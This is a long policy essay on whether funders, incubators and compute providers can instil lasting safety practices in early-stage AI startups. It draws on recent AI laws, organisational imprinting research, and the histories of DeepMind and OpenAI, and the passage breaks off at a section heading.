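# Instilling safety practices in early-stage AI startups through investors, incubators and compute providers

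## Early-stage AI companies and the people who fund and supply them

An early-stage AI company is a young firm that builds AI models, or products that run on them, and relies mainly on outside funding. It usually depends on a few outside organisations. Venture capital firms buy shares in it with money from pension funds, endowments and other limited partners (LPs). Accelerators run fixed-length programmes that give a group of startups some money, teaching and introductions to investors, while incubators give longer, less structured support. Compute providers rent out the chips used to train and run AI models. Model providers sell access to finished models that others build on.

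Investors, incubators and compute providers can all attach safety conditions to their help. An investor could ask for a test plan before investing, or a cloud company could ask what a customer intends to train. Whether this would make AI companies safer depends on which of them could realistically get a young company to adopt safety practices, and on whether those practices would last once the company has new shareholders, serious competitors and several hundred more employees.

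### Three practices at the scale of ten people

The safety practices discussed here are evaluation, security and deployment restraint. The largest AI developers have teams for each, and a small company can afford a modest version of all three. Wrenfield, a fictional example, is a ten-person company that sells software that plans experiments for small biology laboratories and orders the materials. The software runs on another company's model, which Wrenfield accesses over the internet and pays for by use.

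Evaluation means testing a model or product for dangerous abilities, failures and misuse, before and after release. Wrenfield could keep a file of 200 test requests and have an engineer run it before each update. Most would be ordinary jobs the software should get right, but some would be orders it should refuse, such as the ingredients of a toxin split across several harmless-looking purchases. An engineer might take a week to write the file, and would add a new test whenever a customer reported a bad answer.

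Security means protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code, credentials and user data from theft or tampering. Wrenfield holds its customers' unpublished research and credentials that let its software spend their money, though it has no weights of its own. A sensible first step is to give everyone on staff a hardware login key, a small device that costs a few tens of dollars and blocks most attempts to log in with a stolen password.

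Deployment restraint means delaying, limiting or refusing a release, customer or use because of its risks. For example, Wrenfield could switch off automatic ordering for a list of hazardous materials, so that a person has to approve each such order. This costs little in cash, but Wrenfield may well lose sales, since a competitor without the delay will look better in a demonstration. Restraint is probably the hardest of the three practices to get from a young company by asking, because it can reduce the revenue that founders need to show their next investor, while tests and login keys take some staff time.

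### From two founders to 200 staff

Wrenfield's figures are invented too, though the order of events is a common one.

At first, the two founders fund the company with their savings and accept a model provider's standard terms of use with a click. If they refused the terms, they would have no product until they rewrote the software to run on a rival's model, which might take only days while the company is this small.

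Four months later they join an accelerator, which pays $200,000 for 6 percent of the company and spends three months teaching them to sell. If the accelerator insisted on login keys and a written test plan, the founders would almost certainly agree, because they are short of cash, the conditions are cheap to meet, and by refusing they would lose both the money and the introductions to investors. If it imposed a stricter condition, such as a ban on selling to any laboratory whose identity they haven't checked, they might choose another accelerator without that rule.

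The seed round comes next and is usually a startup's first outside investment apart from an accelerator's cheque. Wrenfield raises $3 million from a small venture firm and a dozen individuals to pay for its first ten staff. All the investors sign SAFEs, short standard contracts that give them future shares and usually no vote or board seat. Wrenfield can easily replace an individual who is investing $50,000 and wants a safety condition. The venture firm, which is investing $2 million, has more influence but loses most of it once Wrenfield has the money.

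Eighteen months later, Wrenfield raises $15 million in its Series A, the first large round from institutional investors, with one venture firm leading. The lead investor spends weeks on due diligence, checking the company before it invests, and then negotiates a much longer contract, typically with a board seat and a veto over some decisions. Wrenfield would find this investor hard to refuse, because a new search could take months, the company has cash for perhaps five, and other firms would wonder why the first one withdrew.

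By the time Wrenfield has 200 staff, it has $20 million in annual revenue, several more investors and a multi-year contract for reserved chips. Any single investor has less leverage over it, because a company with revenue can often raise money elsewhere or delay raising it. The compute provider's position is probably stronger, since moving a large workload to another cloud can take months and other clouds may not have the spare capacity. Big customers have also begun to send security questionnaires, and losing a customer that brings in a tenth of revenue would hurt Wrenfield more than annoying a shareholder would.

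At each of these steps, what a company stands to lose by refusing safety requirements depends less on the sum involved than on how easily it could get the same thing from someone who doesn't impose them. This makes it harder to influence companies early. An accelerator meets a company when the company has little money and few habits to undo, but a promising team, at least, can turn to plenty of other accelerators and seed investors.

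Some startups skip most of these steps. In August 2026 four senior Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate the experimental side of research. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its seed money came from Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures and others, including Google's parent, Alphabet, which is also supplying computing power for at least the first year. The founders may have more bargaining power than Alphabet, even though it is both a shareholder and the compute provider, because people with their record could presumably have found money and chips elsewhere.

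### Bought, adapted and self-trained models

Startups also differ in where their model comes from, which affects what can go wrong and who can intervene.

Wrenfield began by building on another company's model. That provider built the model's general abilities, including any dangerous ones, and a careful provider will have tested for them. Wrenfield adds tools, a budget and access to customers' data, so its tests should concentrate on what the software does with those. The model provider can influence Wrenfield more directly than any other outsider, because every request goes through its servers and it can close Wrenfield's account.

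A startup that adapts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has no such provider behind it. Suppose that after its Series A Wrenfield downloads one and trains it further on laboratory records. The extra training can weaken the refusals that the original developer built in, even when nobody intends it. The developer's test results then no longer describe the model Wrenfield is running, and the developer can't withdraw the download. If Wrenfield publishes its adapted version, it can't withdraw that either, so any restraint has to come before release. That leaves investors and whoever rents Wrenfield its chips to influence its safety practices.

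A startup that trains its own model from scratch can't rely on an earlier developer's tests, and may be the first to find out what the model can do. Its model weights are also valuable enough to steal. Because it needs far more capital and computing power than a company that pays per use for someone else's model, its largest investors and its compute provider have leverage over it that nobody has over a two-person startup using a model through a click-through account.

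### Whom the law covers

The law mostly doesn't require these practices of young companies, which makes the conditions set by investors, incubators and compute providers more important. Three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and all three put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power on such a model. On a plain reading, this excludes a startup that does a little extra training on someone else's enormous open-weight model. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would need 10^11 seconds,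 or about 28 million hours, to reach the threshold. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost around $83 million, more than five times Wrenfield's Series A.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees who handle such risks if they report them. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework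 has to describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities (evaluation), how it reviews the results when deciding whether to deploy (deployment restraint), and how it protects unreleased weights (security).

The fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. So a lab that had raised a billion dollars, trained a frontier model and sold nothing would have to send reports to the state, but would face no fine for failing to send them. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

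California's legislators knew they were leaving small companies out. In their findings, they mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. To address opponents' concerns, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Coverage could still change, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

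New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day and also has two tiers of duties. The law firm Davis Polk describes the heavier tier as a requirement to publish and follow a risk framework, much as in California. An earlier version of the act defined large developers by computing power. The final version uses California's $500 million revenue test and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York sets a stricter deadline than California for disclosing incidents, giving developers 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White.

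Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights that the law goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that whistleblower protections and disclosures to the state start in 2027, while the audits and the framework duty start in January 2028.

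The European Union's AI Act applies to small companies. Its duties depend on what an AI system is for and what a general-purpose model can do, so software for screening job applicants is high-risk whether a five-person firm or a large one sells it. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) do get lighter procedures, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists as simpler technical documents, more proportionate expectations about quality management, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out a system) and tailored caps on penalties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, extends this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes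 that growing companies previously lost the support as soon as they outgrew the SME limits.

Some of this relief is still theoretical. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running. It also lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so a startup that wants to comply early has little to follow. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems that could foreseeably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards, so it could apply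 to a two-person company adapting an open-weight image model.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises from large companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies with frontier models: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. No startup signed it. Most of the six signatories sell startups chips, computing time or access to models, but none of the four layers covers what they should require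 of these customers.

Smaller developers have also had little part in the government's testing arrangements. In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary scheme with leading AI companies under which developers can submit a model for review for up to 30 days before release. The administration chose not to publish the scheme. According to Nolan, it appears to leave out open-weight models, and small and open-source labs worry that customers will move towards closed models that look "government-approved".

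Many founders and investors are happy with light regulation. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) found that founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October expected it to raise profits, at least in defence and security. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". The mood at one week of industry events is weak evidence of what investors would put in a contract, but it gives little reason to think they are eager to set the missing rules themselves.

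Wrenfield has 200 staff and $20 million in revenue. The main duties of any of the three state laws would apply to it only if its revenue grew 25-fold and it had trained a frontier model. Ordinary law on data protection, fraud and defective products covers it from the first day, but doesn't generally require it to test for dangerous abilities or hold back a release. If the founders adopt such practices when the company has ten people, hardly any law would require it to keep them through years of growth and several changes in who owns and runs it.

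## Research on whether choices made at founding last

Sociologists call the lasting effect of an organisation's early choices imprinting, a term borrowed from biology, where it describes how a gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*, in which the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that industries tend to keep the forms of organisation that were usual when they began, even generations later. He gave three possible reasons: the old form may still be the best one for the job, people inside the organisation may have interests and beliefs tied to it, or the organisation may face so little competition that it can survive with an inferior form.

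Most AI startups have serious competitors, so weak competition won't protect a safety practice that loses sales. To last, the practice would have to be useful to the company or be supported by people who want to keep it.

In a 2013 review of the field, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave the definition of imprinting that most researchers now use. It has three parts: a short sensitive period when an organisation is unusually open to influence, an imprint (a feature that reflects its surroundings at the time), and persistence of that feature after the surroundings have changed a lot. On this definition, the test plan that an accelerator asked Wrenfield to write would count as an imprint if the company still followed it after the Series A, under a new chief executive and with a competitor that skips such tests, but not just because it did so six months later.

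Marquis and Tilcsik describe sensitive periods as periods of transition, so founding may not be the only one, and a Series A might be another. An investor who arrives then could add a good practice or remove an existing one.

### How an early choice can outlive its reasons

Hiring is probably the simplest way for a founder's choices to last. Founders pick the first staff, who interview the next ones, and people tend to favour colleagues who share their idea of good work. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021) found that the non-founders who join in a startup's first year are critical to explaining how well it performs, but they did not study whether anyone's habits lasted. Beckman and Burton (2008) studied persistence more directly in *Founding the Future*. They found that the founding team's work experience and the functions the company first set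 up predicted the backgrounds of its later top managers and its later structure. Teams with narrow experience had trouble broadening. If none of Wrenfield's first ten staff has worked in security, the company may find it hard to add that skill when it has fifty.

The first person to hold a job can also leave an imprint on it, good or bad. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), M. Diane Burton and Christine Beckman studied how the first holder of a position in a young firm affected how quickly later holders left. When the first holder had an unusual background for the job, all the successors left at high rates. But successors whose background matched the first holder's left less often, even when that background was unusual for the profession. If Wrenfield's first head of testing is a toxicologist who reads every flagged order personally, the job may develop around that habit. A conventional software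 tester who takes over may well leave within a year despite having the usual qualifications, while a second toxicologist would probably stay.

Routines work less visibly. If Wrenfield's engineers can't release an update until the 200 test requests have run, a new engineer learns the tests as part of the release process and may never hear the argument for them. Someone then has to decide to remove the tests, whereas a test that somebody has to remember to run can lapse when that person goes on holiday.

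Practices also support one another, so it is hard to change one alone. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, give the example of a startup that invests heavily in training. It gains more than other firms from careful hiring and low staff turnover, because it loses more when a trained employee leaves. They add that staff learn more easily what a company expects of them when its practices are consistent. A safety practice that nothing else in the company relies on lacks both kinds of support.

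Identity may be the strongest reason that founding choices last, and it is certainly the hardest to measure. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) defines identity as the features of an organisation that staff and outsiders take for granted. It argues that changing one of these features leaves people confused and often angry. For example, a university can replace its textbooks every year, but it would find it very hard to turn a liberal arts curriculum into vocational training.

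Showing that stories like these explain anything is harder than telling them. In *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) complain that when researchers saw a trait persist, they mostly assumed imprinting was at work without explaining the process. To get further, researchers have to record what founders intended, check what became of it, and follow the companies long enough to see what harm change did them.

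### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

Researchers at Stanford University studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley. In 1994 they listed 676 firms that had started in the previous ten years and had more than ten employees. They wrote to 250 of them, and 109 agreed to take part. Later rounds added more firms, some of them very young, until 186 chief executives had agreed. The firms worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical or biological technology. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001, *Labor Pains*).

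Trained students interviewed each chief executive, who then named the founder best able to describe the firm's origins and the person who knew most about its staffing. The interviewers asked the founder whether he or she had started the firm with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind," and asked the chief executive the same question about the present. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently.

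The answers differed in three ways: what would attach staff to the firm, how the firm would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. The first two had three options each and the third had four, giving 36 possible combinations. Five of these formed coherent and recognisable types, which the researchers called employment blueprints. The counts below, from Hannan and colleagues, cover the 156 firms with usable interviews.

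| Blueprint | What attaches staff | How the firm chooses them | How it coordinates work | Founders who held it | Of those firms, CEO held it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task at hand | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
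| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for a defined role | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task at hand | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |

The other 70 founders' answers fitted none of the five models. The engineering model was the local default. Star firms resembled university science departments, while commitment firms drew on the legend of Hewlett-Packard as a corporate family.

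Founders were speaking years later, so they may have described what their company had become. The researchers reasonably address this concern with a separate measure of how many managers and administrators each firm employed. It was closely related to the blueprint the founder remembered, and unrelated to the one the current chief executive described. If people had been revising their accounts of the past to fit the present, the chief executive's answer should have matched the staffing measure more closely. In the first 100 firms, founders' blueprints also helped to explain which personnel policies a company adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed a full-time human resources manager.

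This is fairly good evidence that founders' ideas influence their companies later on, but it doesn't yet show that the effects are hard to reverse. Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri later used the same sample to study what venture capitalists change in a company.

### What it cost to change a blueprint

Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001. Their analysis of failure covers 154 firms, 28 of which failed. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, disappeared without a trace, or sold itself in a deal that the press and analysts saw as a failure.

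They estimated each firm's hazard of failure, meaning the rate at which firms that are still alive fail, month by month. Their model makes the hazard an exponential function of a firm's characteristics, so each characteristic adds a number to the exponent and thereby multiplies the hazard. For firms that had changed their blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive, this number was 1.18:

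e^1.18 = e^1 × e^0.18 ≈ 2.72 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25

Firms that had changed both had a coefficient of 1.13, which means their hazard was about 3.1 times that of otherwise similar firms that had changed neither.

Even with a tripled hazard, most firms that changed could still survive for years. If a stable firm failed at a rate of 2% a year, its chance of failing within five years would be about 10%. At 3.25 times that rate, the chance would be about 28%. The estimate is also imprecise, as expected with 28 failures. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to about 9 times.

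Hiring an outside chief executive while keeping the blueprint showed no such effect. The coefficient of −0.12 would mean a hazard about 11% lower, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hannan and colleagues take this as support for their view that staff care more about the terms on which they work than about who is in charge. That may be right, but only 18 firms had made this change. The range, calculated the same way, runs from roughly a sixth of the normal hazard to nearly five times it, so the study was too small to rule out a large danger from a new chief executive alone.

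Changing the blueprint made no clear difference to a firm's chance of going public. Among the 42 firms that went public after joining the study, those that had changed their blueprint under existing leadership grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly than those that had kept theirs. Compounded over three years, that difference would make a firm that kept its blueprint worth 5.8 times as much as one that changed it. It's hard to take a gap this large literally, because it comes from so few companies during the dot-com boom and crash.

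Baron and colleagues tested one possible reason why a change in ideas about staffing would hurt a company, which is that people leave. Annual turnover averaged about 13% in the 101 firms for which they had figures between 1991 and 1995. It was higher in firms where the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's, and it rose with the number of dimensions that had changed. They estimated that changing all three dimensions, rather than none, raised turnover by about 4 percentage points a year. That estimate looks too low, because they modelled the square root of turnover and then squared the difference between the two predictions. Squaring each prediction first gives, in their simplest model, turnover of about 7% a year for the stable firm and 21% for the changed one.

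The people who left seem to have been mostly long-serving employees. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower, after allowing for recent turnover. Baron and colleagues call this evidence exploratory because they had no direct record of who left. They also found that firms with higher turnover later had slower revenue growth.

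For safety practices, the loss of long-serving staff probably matters most, because they remember why a practice exists. At an ordinary turnover rate of 13% a year, about four of Wrenfield's first ten employees would remain after six years. If the company had grown to 200 people, those four would be 2% of the staff.

These findings don't establish which way the causation runs. The interviews compared two points in time, so they don't show exactly when a blueprint changed, and a firm that was losing people might have changed its blueprint to stop them leaving. In the failure analysis, the change came before the failure, because the researchers counted only failures after a firm had joined the study. But a company in trouble might change its blueprint and then fail because of the original trouble. Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue, industry and venture funding, and searched the interviews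 for common causes of blueprint change without finding any. These checks help, but early trouble in a private company often doesn't show up in its revenue.

### Half the firms changed anyway

Hannan and colleagues found that 49% of the firms had moved away from the founder's blueprint by the time of the interviews, when the typical firm was only about six years old. Counting by category gives a lower figure of 40%, since the founder's and chief executive's blueprints fell into the same category at 94 of the 156 firms (60%). The gap is probably due to firms that went from one unclassifiable blueprint to another.

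The finding that change harms a firm is weaker evidence of permanence than it may seem. The harm keeps a practice in place only if managers foresee it and think it outweighs the gain. Some evidence suggests they do. Baron and colleagues noticed that the changes that drove out the most staff were generally also the rarer ones, and no commitment firm in their data had become a bureaucracy. Still, a founder who expects to run out of cash in five months will readily accept a higher risk of failure in year four.

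None of the commitment firms failed, but there were only about 11 of them, so this result needs even more care. With an overall failure rate of 18%, a random group of 11 firms would have no failures about 11% of the time (0.82^11 ≈ 0.11). Startups founded on shared values may be unusually robust, but these firms may also have been lucky or had founders who were good at several things at once.

The sample leaves out the period that would matter most to an accelerator. Firms had to reach ten employees to be included, so the study has no data on companies that failed with four employees, or on founders who dropped their first blueprint in month three and then did well. Wrenfield would have finished its accelerator and spent some of its seed money before it qualified.

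The main limit in applying this research to AI companies is that the Stanford team measured employment practices, which may behave quite differently from safety practices. Employment terms affect everyone in a company every day, while a file of test requests affects only the engineer who runs it. Hannan and colleagues' theory implies that this difference matters. They expect change to be dangerous only when it affects a company's identity, and they note that products, production processes, owners and senior leaders regularly change without affecting it. On that view, most safety practices at most startups are peripheral, and a company could drop them without anyone resigning.

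The exception would be a company whose staff joined because of its approach to safety. The theory predicts that abandoning the approach would badly damage such a company, and that the people who cared most about it would leave. Their departure would remove the main internal opposition to the next change, so even serious damage would not necessarily lead the company to restore the practice.

### When the founders leave

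Baron and colleagues' data suggest that a blueprint is much more likely to last while a founder is in charge. The blueprint was unchanged on every dimension in 64% of firms where a founder was still chief executive, but in only 24% of firms where someone else had taken over. Some boards presumably replaced the founder because they wanted a different kind of company, so the founder's departure may not have caused the change.

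Replacing the chief executive raised staff turnover, but most of this effect disappeared once Baron and colleagues accounted for changes to the blueprint. Staff seem to have reacted mainly to the new chief executive's changes. Among firms that had changed their blueprint, turnover was somewhat higher where the first chief executive was still in post, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Hannan and colleagues suggest that people expect newcomers to change things and feel betrayed when the person who made the original promise breaks it. If so, a successor can drop a founder's safety practice with less resistance from staff than the founder would face.

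An imprint can survive the founders' exit, at least in name. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) studied a social venture from the inside after its founders had left early on. The remaining staff kept the founding values alive, while the new leaders reworked them and connected them to new purposes. The original imprint lasted, but its function and form changed. The study covers only one organisation, and people who join a social venture probably care more about its values than the average software engineer cares about an employer's. Still, something similar could happen at Wrenfield. Under a third chief executive, the sales team could still be showing the 200 test requests to nervous customers, with nobody adding new ones or holding back an update that fails them.

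Founders also revise their own designs. *Adaptation or Persistence?* (2021) treats a new venture's organisation as something that emerges and is then revised. How founders see themselves seems to affect how readily they make changes. In a 2020 study of startups in a young industry, Tiona Zuzul and Mary Tripsas found that founders who saw themselves as discoverers experimented and changed course as conditions shifted, while those who saw themselves as revolutionaries rejected potentially useful changes that would have made their company less novel. A founder of the second kind might keep a safety practice for longer, provided they saw it as part of what made the company novel.

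The most detailed account of how founders make a practice last is *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (Becker 2025, *Administrative Science Quarterly*), which draws on the archives of Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments, from its founding in 1846 to 1990. Carl Zeiss wanted extreme precision and wanted to design microscopes by calculation at a time when lens makers worked by trial and error. The physicist Ernst Abbe joined him in 1866 and worked out the necessary theory by 1872. Both aims were still visible in the company's work more than a century later.

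Becker identifies four ways in which the two men brought this about. First, they made early decisions about jobs, departments, hiring and products that fitted their aims, so the company had specialists in calculation and later whole offices of them. Second, they taught people directly. For two years Abbe questioned a new employee, Max Fischer, for two hours every day about everything he had done, down to individual letters, and stopped only when he was satisfied that Fischer would act as Abbe himself would. Third, they set an example that later managers consciously copied. Fourth, after transferring the company to a foundation in 1891, Abbe wrote statutes of 122 paragraphs that required, among other things, at least one member of the management board to be a scientific expert.

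Abbe wrote the statutes after about two decades of designing microscopes scientifically, and he said their purpose was to make permanent something the company already did. Carl Zeiss didn't rely on written standards either. In the mid-1880s he inspected a worker's microscope stands without a word, had him carry them to the anvil, and smashed them one after another with a hammer.

The Second World War then provided something close to an experiment. Zeiss lost its patent documents and technical drawings. In 1945, before Soviet forces took over Jena, the US Army took 77 of its most important staff west, where they started a new company. Even without most of the documents, they set up calculation and development offices on the old pattern and gave department heads the same broad responsibilities as before.

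Becker chose Zeiss because it was an extreme case of persistence with a good archive, so the case can show how imprinting works but not how often it happens. The study would not have included an optical firm that was just as devoted to precision but went bankrupt. Abbe also arrived twenty years after the founding, which supports Marquis and Tilcsik's point that later transitions can be sensitive periods too. Zeiss is a poor guide to AI startups because its precision had two advantages that deployment restraint at a venture-backed startup would lack. Customers paid for precision, and a foundation owned the company, so no new shareholders could come in and challenge that precision.

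### What this predicts for safety practices

None of these researchers measured evaluation, security or deployment restraint, so any prediction about AI companies from their work is an extrapolation. Still, the research suggests that a safety practice is more likely to last if a company builds it into roles, hiring and routines than if it only writes it down.

Burton and O'Reilly (2004), in *Walking the Talk*, provide some support for this from the Stanford data. They separated what a company's leaders said they valued from the personnel practices it had, focusing on workplaces that invest in staff and expect loyalty in return. Values and practices were each associated with a lower chance of failure and a higher chance of going public, and each tended to amplify the benefit of the other. The study measured business success, so applying its findings to persistence is my guess, but a natural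 one, because staff who see a stated value at work in their own jobs have more reason to defend it.

At Wrenfield, a weak safety practice would be a two-page policy, written to satisfy an accelerator, saying that the company tests its software before every update. A stronger one would include a release system that blocks an update until the tests have run, a named employee whose job includes adding new tests, and an interview question about a time when the candidate delayed a launch. The stronger version would take more work, perhaps several weeks of staff time in the first year, but anyone who wanted to remove it would have to rewrite the release system, change a colleague's job and explain why.

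Security probably fits this approach best, since a login system that requires a hardware key will keep requiring it whoever runs the company. Evaluation can also become routine, but it will stop being useful unless someone keeps the tests up to date. Deployment restraint is harder to build in, because each decision to hold something back has to be made afresh while a particular customer is waiting. Wrenfield can give an employee the authority to block hazardous orders, but a later chief executive can quickly revoke it.

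Written rules may still matter when someone can enforce them. Abbe's statutes legally bound his successors at Zeiss, whereas an accelerator's template policy would not bind a startup's later leaders. A startup can quickly write a document that nobody uses and nobody outside the company can enforce, and the prediction is about documents of that kind.

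## What happened to founding safety commitments at four AI companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each made explicit safety promises when they were young, and each has since become very large or part of a very large company. Character.AI promised much less and released a chatbot that became popular with teenagers. Their histories are a rough test of whether a safety promise lasts longer when a company builds it into its structure, or when outsiders can enforce it.

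### DeepMind: promises from a buyer

DeepMind was a London research lab just over three years old when Google bought it in January 2014. TechYes' *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots* cites a report in The Information that DeepMind's founders required, as a condition of the sale, a joint ethics board that would write rules for what Google could do with the technology. TIME reported in 2024 that the founders also got Google to promise never to use DeepMind's work for military or surveillance purposes.

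DeepMind's founders had bargaining power before the sale, because Google wanted them and they could have refused. Once the sale closed, Google owned the company it had made the promises to. DeepMind could hardly sue its own parent, and Google never named the members of the ethics board, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board did anything.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence through a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The likely reason, according to an article on TechYes, is that DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and Google wanted commercial products in return for its money. DeepMind depended on that money, so it couldn't credibly threaten to leave.

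In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google responded with a set of AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, announced the change with Google's James Manyika. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on condition of limits on military use, but he publicly defended dropping a similar limit. This differs from the pattern in the Stanford study, where firms mostly kept their blueprint while a founder was in charge.

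Staff objected, with little effect. About 200 people, roughly 5% of Google DeepMind, signed a letter in May 2024 asking it to end its military contracts, according to TIME. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a first-hand account from 2026, describes a later campaign to stop Google from signing a military AI deal without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The writer, who has since left, wanted the company's ethical commitments "to hold under pressure". One resignation is weak evidence of how many others left, but it fits the prediction that abandoning a commitment drives out the people most likely to defend the next one.

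Most of DeepMind's safety measures as of December 2026 date from after Google bought it in 2014. It tests its models for dangerous capabilities and protects their weights under a framework it published in 2024. SB 53 now requires Google to have such a framework.

### OpenAI: a charity in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders relied on its legal form, setting it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. In a press release reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

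In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added an unusual promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. If another project that was careful about safety and shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a project met these conditions, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

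The first serious pressure was the cost of computing. In 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars, which it didn't think a charity could raise. It created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, in which investors and staff could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. For the first investors the limit was 100 times, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the cap as a safety measure, arguing that limiting shareholders' returns gave the company less reason to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

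In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, its largest investor. The board could legally have let them leave, but OpenAI would have lost almost all its staff.

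OpenAI's case counts against the idea that staff protect a company's founding commitments, because its staff used their leverage against the board that the founders had created to protect the mission. Many may have sincerely thought that Altman would protect it better. They also had a financial reason to want him back, since employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

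Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to this crisis. In December 2024 the company proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed course in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

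The two officials had this influence because the founders set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015. A charity has to use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general supervise whether it does. If OpenAI had begun as an ordinary startup, neither official would have had a comparable say in who controlled it ten years later. The founders' decision has probably constrained later managers more than any other early choice at these four companies.

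### What OpenAI agreed to, and what happened next

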